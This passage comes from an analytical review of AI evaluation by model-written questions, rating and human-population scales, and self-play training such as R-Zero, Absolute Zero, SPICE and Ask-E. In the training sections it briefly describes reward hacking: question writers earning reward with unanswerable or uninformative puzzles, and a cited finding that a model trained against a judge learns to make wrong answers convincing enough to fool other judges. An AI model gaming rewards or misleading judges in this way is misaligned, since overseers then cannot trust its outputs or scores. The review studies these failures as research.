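Xu and colleagues tested four models at two reasoning settings each, and Henniger and Poesia tested two. These comparisons are cleaner because only the amount of reasoning differs. In all six, the version that reasoned more was better at both solving and writing, but the size of the effect varied a lot. In MathDuels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 417 points lower in each role when it reasoned less, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 680 points lower as a solver and only 175 lower as a writer.

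Correlations depend heavily on which models are compared. Suppose four strong models beat four weak ones on two tests, but within each group the order on one test is unrelated to the order on the other. The rank correlation between the tests will still average 0.76. The eight models that Marro and colleagues tested also split into four strong and four weak, so a correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 is little evidence that their method puts the best four in the right order.

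Testers mostly want to compare the best models with one another. Among the ten best solvers in The Token Games, the correlation between writing and solving is about 0.3. Without GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which lead in both roles, the correlation is slightly negative. In MathDuels, the correlation among the ten best solvers is 0.66, no lower than in the whole pool. Ten models are too few to tell which contest is more typical. The weak version of the claim is probably true across a wide range of models, but it's unclear how much testers can learn from a model's questions about small differences among the best models.

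### Skill, instructions and willingness

A model can also get a low writing score for reasons other than ability. In SepaRank, Claude Opus 4.8 scored low as a writer because it explained its programs so clearly. In The Token Games, it ranked fourth of 18 as a writer, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which solved more of its opponents' puzzles. The models in SepaRank ran at their lowest reasoning settings, which may explain some of the difference. But a model trained to be clear and honest may also write more cooperative questions than one that tries to beat its opponents.

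The difficulty of the questions a model writes also depends on its instructions. In tests by Xu and colleagues, solvers made about five times as many errors when the same four models wrote questions with the full three-stage procedure instead of a simple prompt. Marro and colleagues warn against treating writing strength as a capability outside the contest, because it depends on the prompts and other details of the set-up. They regard answering strength as easier to interpret because, other things equal, a model that answers hard questions well is more capable.

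A low score for writing questions therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. A high score is better evidence that it has the ability, provided the questions are fair, though part of the score may be due to whoever wrote the prompt.

### Validation beyond human-written tests

The main reason to trust the new measures so far is that they broadly agree with tests people wrote, but researchers want to use them on models that those tests can no longer rank. If the two agreed perfectly, the new measures' only advantage would be lower cost, and where they disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong.

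Henniger and Poesia compare their contest, The Token Games, with five benchmarks written by people or built from human work. GPT-5.5 is ahead of GPT-5.4 on four of the benchmarks and almost tied with it on the fifth, a set of text adventure games. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 leads by 301 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 85% of duels between them. The contest may measure a real strength that the benchmarks don't, or GPT-5.4 may just be especially good at writing puzzles about hashing.

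Henniger and Poesia see it as an advantage that their contest spreads out the best models' scores. The top five models' scores span 29% of the contest's score range, compared with 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But a test can also spread models out by measuring something irrelevant.

They can at least rule out one explanation for the disagreements. When they treated the three repetitions of their tournament as separate tournaments, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.95, from which they estimate a reliability of 0.98 for the whole tournament. The usual formula for the effect of noise is

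observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Noise in The Token Games lowers its correlations with other tests by only about 0.01, because the square root of 0.98 is 0.99. The rest of the disagreement must come from noise or faults in the other tests, or from differences in what the tests measure.

Human-written tests have faults. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning questions. The instructions require a one-word answer, but for 52 of the 1,000 questions the answer key has two words, such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions gets all 52 wrong. A new measure that matched such a test perfectly would reproduce its mistakes.

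Better evidence could come from a rehearsal, in which researchers use a weak model in place of people and check the results with tests that people can still mark. Marro and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 as the final judge, but the test had too few cases to be conclusive. In a more demanding rehearsal by Hernández-Orallo, a 14-billion-parameter model estimated the difficulty of the sequences, and its estimates predicted fairly well which ones GPT-5.6 Sol would fail.

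His results also show that such a method can fail to produce hard enough sequences. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference model, only 32 sequences passed the checks, and the hardest came to 190 bits. On that model's scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success would fall below one third only at 283 bits, so no sequence was hard enough to bring it that low. A successful rehearsal would therefore support using a method across a gap of similar size, but not across every gap.

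Researchers could also check whether ratings predict results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as which model will be the first to prove an open conjecture in Lean. If the ratings predicted such results correctly for several generations of models, there would be some reason to trust them even after people could no longer write the questions.

Agreement between new measures with different weaknesses would also help, but so far their top rankings differ. The Token Games ranks GPT-5.4 above GPT-5.5, while SepaRank ranks GPT-5.5 first. The models had different reasoning settings in the two contests, so a fair comparison would need the same models at the same settings.

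### What ratings leave out

Han and colleagues argue that any absolute scale makes it difficult to test beyond human ability, and that researchers should measure models relative to one another instead. Relative measurement doesn't need a fixed standard, but the resulting rating doesn't describe what a model can do.

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. The company can't tell from a rating of 1900 whether its model can do this. Even the weakest model in the pool might be able to, or even the strongest might not. Keeping an old model in the pool as a fixed point, as Xu and colleagues do with Grok 4.1 Fast, shows how far newer models have moved ahead of it, but not what that lead means for any particular task.

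Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the world's population as the reference point, because the population of models changes so quickly. They have 18 scales for different kinds of ability and knowledge. The level of a task depends on the share of all people who would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

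The base B sets how fast the levels rise. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. A model at level 3 in reasoning can do reasoning tasks that about one person in a thousand can do, regardless of which other models exist.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from results on school tests and other public data. They give a language model a test question, the share of the tested group that got it right and a description of that group. The model then estimates the share for the whole world, allowing for things like age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. If 60% of the tested pupils got a question right and the model estimates 20% for the world, the question is at level 0.7.

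The method was tested by using it to estimate a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best version had low errors, which is encouraging, but extrapolating from a subgroup to the whole sample is a much smaller step than extrapolating from a group of pupils to everyone on Earth.

These scales are most useful up to the level of the best people. With a base of 10, a task that only one person in the world can do is just below level 10, and a task that nobody can do has no finite level. Evidence is scarce at much lower levels, since finding even a few people who succeed at level 5 would mean testing hundreds of thousands. The scales could show that a model is better than everyone at something, but not by how much.

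Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the population scales, avoids this ceiling by measuring difficulty in bits. His scale depends on the reference model, though perhaps only slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success falls below one third at 190 bits when Qwen3-14B is the reference model, and at 178 bits when it is Phi-4, a model of the same size from another family. Across ten models, the abilities he measures have a rank correlation of 0.76 with Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94.

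A result in bits is still hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol has an even chance of success at about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87. The difference of 73 bits corresponds to a search about 10²² times as long, but this does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is 10²² times as capable. The test also contains only sequences. The company worried about cyberattacks cannot use either kind of absolute scale in place of a test of the attack itself.

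### Whether ability lies on one line

Using a single rating also assumes that ability lies on a single scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) disputes. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings. To turn that into one number, someone has to divide the possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. The paper argues that for any such scheme, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

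They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with errors that few people would make. A model that fails an easy question may therefore still be extremely capable overall, and one that does brilliantly on one type of task may not be capable elsewhere. The second point applies to question writing as much as to IQ tests, so a model that writes excellent mathematics problems might be unable to write a fair question about a picture.

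Rating formulas make wrong predictions when models beat each other in a cycle. Suppose model A beats B in 70% of their duels, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, because each has a speciality that the next one lacks. However many duels they play, the formula gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, when one model in each pair actually wins 70%.

The best reply is that models' results on different tests are correlated. SepaRank's correlation of 0.94 with a benchmark average would be surprising if there were no common factor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel respond to a similar point about IQ by saying that such correlations hold at best in one species. That response is weaker here because these correlations come from language models themselves.

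But the common factor may exist only because companies have so far improved many skills at once. It may not persist in a model developed differently, and it may be missing in the very models that people can no longer test directly. One number is probably enough to tell GPT-4o from GPT-5.5. For models close to the top, publishing separate ratings for different skills makes more sense, as Xu and colleagues do for solving and writing. Someone who only wants problems solved can then ignore a low writing rating such as Grok 4.20's.

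## Training models by having them write questions

The argument about tests also applies to training, because a human answer or preference can't reliably correct a model that is more knowledgeable than the person who supplied it. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times and gets it right 12 times, but the answer key has the same wrong answer as the other four attempts. The usual scoring in reinforcement learning then gives each wrong attempt a score of +1.7 and each correct one −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

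Yang and colleagues report in their survey that this kind of training can tolerate some marking errors, and that accepting wrong answers generally does more damage than rejecting right ones. Errors do more harm if the model can learn to exploit the marker's weaknesses. The survey cites a 2026 finding by Zhou that a model trained to satisfy a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and that these answers can fool other judges too. People comparing two long proofs could presumably be fooled in the same way.

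Developers also run out of useful questions, because a model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Absolute Zero* that a model that has surpassed people may have little left to learn from tasks people write.

### Where tasks and rewards can come from

Yang and colleagues sort training methods by what people have to keep supplying as training goes on. Their ladder has five levels:

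| Level | Source of rewards | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer or judgment for each item | People |
| L1 | A reusable judge built from human preferences or criteria | People |
| L2 | The model's own confidence or agreement, an existing reference, or the result of running something | Mostly people |
| L3 | Much the same as L2 | Models generate or discover tasks during training |
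| L4 | Rewards, tasks and the model all develop together | The same loop, within limits that people set |

A higher level means that people do less of the work, not that the model is better. L4 is an ideal, and even at that level people choose the goals, set safety limits and carry out independent checks.

The rewards at L2 vary widely in reliability. A model's confidence, or the agreement among its answers, can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. (Peer prediction has a similar problem with shared mistakes.) A program's output doesn't depend on what the model believes, but tests can be incomplete, and a proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement.

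### A question writer and a solver

Self-play is the best-known way to reach L3. It is usually modeled on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of a board game determine who won, but when one copy of a language model writes questions and another answers them, something else has to determine which answers are right.

The writer also needs a reward that, as in Ask-E, discourages both impossible and trivial questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward questions of middling difficulty. The solver answers each question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward before any penalty for repetition is

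1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

If five of the ten answers match, p is 0.5 and the writer's reward is 1. If nine match, p is 0.9 and the reward is 0.2.

Since p measures agreement and not correctness, the formula also rewards questions with no right answer. If the writer asks for the result of a coin flip and the solver answers at random, the average reward is about 0.75. R-Zero trains the solver on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers match, and the coin-flip question would pass that filter 89% of the time.

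Absolute Zero and SPICE, a system from Meta, use other formulas:

| Solver's success rate | R-Zero | SPICE | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

R-Zero counts an answer as a success if it matches the most common answer. In the original paper, Absolute Zero's reward is 1 minus the success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, although Yang and colleagues describe it as peaking at 50%. This reward favours hard questions, but if a question is too hard, the solver often fails every attempt and the writer gets nothing. With eight attempts, the writer's average reward is highest when the chance of success is about 26%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) finds that the best success rate is around 20% for a similar reward.

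The same paper argues that a clever enough writer can earn high rewards while teaching the solver nothing. For example, the writer could present a program that scrambles a number from 1 to 4 in a way too laborious to work out by hand, and ask which number went in. A solver that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, which is almost ideal for the writer under Absolute Zero's formula.

### Answers from code, votes and documents

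**Running code.** In Absolute Zero, one model both writes and solves the tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program squares a whole number and returns the last digit, so that 7 gives 9. The solver may have to predict the output from the input, find any input that gives 9, such as 3 or 7, or write the program from several examples. Python computes the outputs, so the model can write tasks without knowing them. Absolute Zero also runs each program twice and rejects it if the results differ, though a program that returns a fair coin flip would still pass half the time.

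Zhao and colleagues started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's combined average on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training tasks were all about programs. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems from human-curated data, had a combined average of 48.6.

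Larger Qwen models gained more, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose only from 16.0 to 19.2. Ordinary training on human-curated problems brought the same model to 20.5.

**Majority vote.** R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a question writer and a solver, and trains them in turn. The trained writer produces 8,000 questions, and the solver's most common answer to each becomes the answer key, so R-Zero needs no program to check answers. The solver then trains on the questions that pass a filter, and the cycle repeats.

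Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.58 to 49.07. The same model scored 48.99 after training on human-labelled problems alone, so the self-made questions worked about as well. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems raised the score to 51.34.

**Documents.** *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows the writer a passage from one of 20,000 documents. The writer produces a question and takes the answer from the passage, which the solver can't see. AutoBencher writes tests in much the same way.

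SPICE raised four models' average scores across mathematics and general reasoning tests by 5.7 to 11.9 points. Liu and colleagues also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same models, and SPICE did better in every case. It also beat training on questions from a fixed question-writing model with 32 billion parameters, several times the size of the models being trained. A writer that adapts to the solver may therefore be more useful than a more capable fixed one.

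To check that both the question writer and the solver were improving, they tested later versions of each against an early version of the other. The early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later writers, and later solvers' success rate on the early writer's questions rose from 55% to 85%.

These systems differ in how far beyond human ability they could take a model. SPICE takes its answers from documents people have already written instead of a human answer key. R-Zero needs no outside knowledge, but it also has no outside check. Running code gives independent answers to questions that people may never have asked, but only questions about what programs do.

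Later work has extended self-play to other tasks. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw pictures, so a model can practise answering questions about images without any starting images. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong supervised baselines.

### Why the gains fade

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round of R-Zero and compared the solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct. As the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

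Wrong votes can also reinforce themselves. Suppose six of the solver's ten answers share a mistake and three are right. Training rewards the six, so next time eight may share the mistake and one may be right. The solver would then be more consistent, and any measure based on agreement would wrongly show progress. Yang and colleagues describe an extreme case from a system called SPELL. When its verifier learned only from its own majority votes, errors could build up until it marked every answer correct. SPELL prevents this by checking the verifier against questions whose answers a rule can confirm.

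R-Zero's improvement slowed quickly and then partly reversed:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The largest model made 84% of its total gain in the first round. All three models still scored well above their starting points after four rounds. The larger models peaked later, but three sizes are too few to tell whether a much larger model would keep improving for long.

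The question writer may also become repetitive, because it can keep earning high rewards from one kind of question. R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and reduces the reward for questions in large groups. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.76 in mathematics instead of 49.07, losing about half its gain from training. The penalty compares only wording, so it could miss two questions that test the same idea in different words.

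Liu and colleagues argue that self-play stalls because errors build up as a model trains on its own unverified questions and answers, and because the question writer knows nothing that the solver doesn't. SPICE uses documents to address both problems. The researchers report that training without documents brought limited improvement, but their experiments lasted 640 steps, too few to show whether SPICE would eventually stall too.

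Researchers have tried other remedies. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on R-Zero's code but restores some human supervision. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) gives the writer an extra reward when several versions of the solver disagree, which is close to Ask-E's idea of a calibrated question. However, the solvers would also disagree about a random outcome, such as a coin flip.

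It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from training the writer. When Huang and colleagues trained the solver on questions from an untrained writer, the 4-billion-parameter model made about a third of its full gain in mathematics, and the 8-billion-parameter model about two thirds. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) runs the whole loop without training the writer.

Some of what a question-writing model learns is just formatting. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), the model's reward climbed steadily in the first round, but the part that measured how useful the questions were stayed flat. Nearly all the early progress came from a drop, from 30% to 17%, in the share of responses from which a program couldn't extract a question and answer.

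### Training a model only to ask

In the self-play systems, the solver improves by practising on questions. Pratt and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only to write questions also gets better at answering them. It should, if writing a calibrated question takes the skills needed to answer it.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, with its extended reasoning switched off, in a shortened version of the Ask-E session with three probing questions and one final question. The solvers were 12 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of them better at mathematics than the model in training. The solvers didn't change during training, and the model was never trained on their words. These restrictions were meant to rule out the possibility that the model was simply learning from a stronger one.

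The final question received a reward of +1 if exactly one solver got it right, +0.2 if both did and −0.2 if neither did. Pratt and colleagues found that scoring easy questions higher than hard ones helped, possibly because unclear questions usually get counted as too hard. Each badly formatted turn reduced the reward by 0.05.

Pratt and colleagues also added a bonus for variety, equal to 1 minus the question's average similarity to its five nearest neighbours among the last 5,000 questions. If that similarity is 0.7, a calibrated question earns an extra 0.3, for a total of 1.3. To stop the model from earning the bonus with questions that are original but nonsensical, they multiplied it by the calibration reward, or by zero if that reward was negative. They say that only calibrated questions earn the bonus, but easy questions would earn a fifth of it if the multiplier includes their +0.2 reward.

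A copy of the model in training supplied the answer key, giving one answer per question instead of the three that the Ask-E benchmark requires. This is an even weaker check than a majority vote. But a wrong key probably does less harm here than in R-Zero, because the model isn't trained to repeat the key's answers. A mistaken answer from the copy will usually match neither solver, and the writer loses 0.2.

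The reward therefore indirectly favours questions the model can answer. The model also writes out a solution in its private draft before it asks a question, and training makes drafts that lead to high rewards more likely. So although Pratt and colleagues never reward the model for a correct answer, it gets a lot of practice at solving problems. Any improvement in answering might come from that practice and not from learning to judge difficulty.

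Pratt and colleagues did three training runs, each with 200 steps of 256 sessions, or 51,200 sessions per run. The runs used different random seeds, which change the order of the solver pairs and the sampling of the model's words. The share of calibrated questions rose in all three, at least according to the scoring used in training.

They then tested the model on four sets of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The table shows the average share of attempts that were right:

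| Test | Problems | Before | After, average of three runs | Range of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.06% | 67.36% | 66.81–68.19% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.17% | 57.22% | 54.58–58.75% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.00% | 45.97% | 45.83–46.25% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.91% | 44.90% | 43.94–45.47% |

The model got slightly better on three tests and slightly worse on one. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. It amounts to about seven more correct attempts out of 240, and one of the three runs got only one more right than the untrained model. IMO-AnswerBench is more informative because it has 400 olympiad problems, but there too, one run got only one more attempt right, out of 3,200.

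Pratt and colleagues report that the three runs gained between 0.7 and 1.4 points across the whole suite, an average of 1.1, and conclude that the improvement is real. These figures match an average that weights the four tests equally, so each AIME 2025 problem counts about 13 times as much as one from IMO-AnswerBench. If every problem counts equally, the three runs gained 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1 points, an average of 0.8.

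All three runs also share the same baseline, which is eight attempts per problem by the untrained model. Luck could easily move that model's score on the 400 olympiad problems by half a point, and if its score was unluckily low, all three runs would look better than they are. Checking this with more attempts by the untrained model would take little compute. The results are consistent with a small real gain, but they are weak evidence that learning to write questions makes a model better at answering them.

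### Gains from random rewards

Even a real gain wouldn't show that the reward taught the model anything about mathematics. Yang and colleagues note that random rewards, or rewards for format alone, can raise a model's scores in some settings. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reported this effect for some Qwen models in particular.

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the model has already learned and to how the training procedure works. Roughly, training can strengthen the model's existing habits, which raises the model's scores if those habits usually lead to correct answers.

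This matters for Ask-E, which trained only a Qwen model and gained about a point. Qwen3.5-4B had already been through post-training, so it may have fewer useful behaviors left to strengthen, but the published results don't show whether it does. Pratt and colleagues don't report a run with random rewards. Such a run would have the same sessions, drafts and number of steps, so any extra improvement from the real reward would come from the reward itself.

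Formatting could also explain part of the gain. In training, the model had to finish each probing turn within 4,000 tokens and present its work in a fixed form. In the tests, an attempt counts as wrong if the model runs out of tokens before giving a final answer. A model that learned only to finish more reliably would therefore score higher without being better at mathematics.

The larger gains from self-play are harder to dismiss, though the evidence differs between systems. Absolute Zero's gain on Llama was less than a third of its gain on the Qwen code model of similar size, and R-Zero raised the mathematics scores of two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, by only 2 to 3 points. But SPICE's largest gains, 10.5 and 11.9 points, were on OctoThinker models, so a peculiarity of Qwen can't fully explain SPICE's results.

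### New abilities or existing ones

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it something new or by making it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts before training and 50 of 100 afterwards. On a test that allows one attempt, this looks like a new ability, but the original model could also have solved the problem if given enough attempts.

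Researchers can test for this by giving both versions many attempts and counting the problems each solves at least once. According to Yang and colleagues, some studies find that reinforcement learning makes a model succeed more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Others find that long training extends the range on some difficult tasks, while the gains level off on others. The answer seems to depend on the model, the task and how long training lasts.

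Ask-E has had only a small test of this kind. The untrained model solved 281 of the 400 olympiad problems at least once in eight attempts, and the three trained models solved 288, 286 and 281. The test can't settle the matter because eight attempts are too few to reveal rare successes. Pratt and colleagues say that Ask-E is best suited to skills a model already has to some degree, because a model has to be able to write reasonable questions before it can learn to write better ones.

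Some of Absolute Zero's gains probably also come from drawing out skills the model already had. Training raised the general Qwen2.5-7B model's mathematics average by 10.9 points to about 38, while the version that Qwen's developers had post-trained in the ordinary way scored 37.0. Since two very different kinds of training brought the same model to nearly the same level, much of the ability was probably there after pretraining.

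*Agent0* argues that a model's inherent capabilities limit earlier self-play systems, so it lets the agents use tools. A tool can give a model information it didn't have, such as the result of a long calculation, which a majority vote among the model's own answers can't do.

Making rare successes common could still take a model past people, if some of those successes are beyond what people can do and the training method can identify them. If a model finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts and makes the same mistake in most of the others, a majority vote will reward the mistake. A proof checker would accept the one correct proof, and training could then make it more common. None of these experiments has tested this on a model that surpasses people. The largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the R-Zero, SPICE and Ask-E experiments had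 8 billion.
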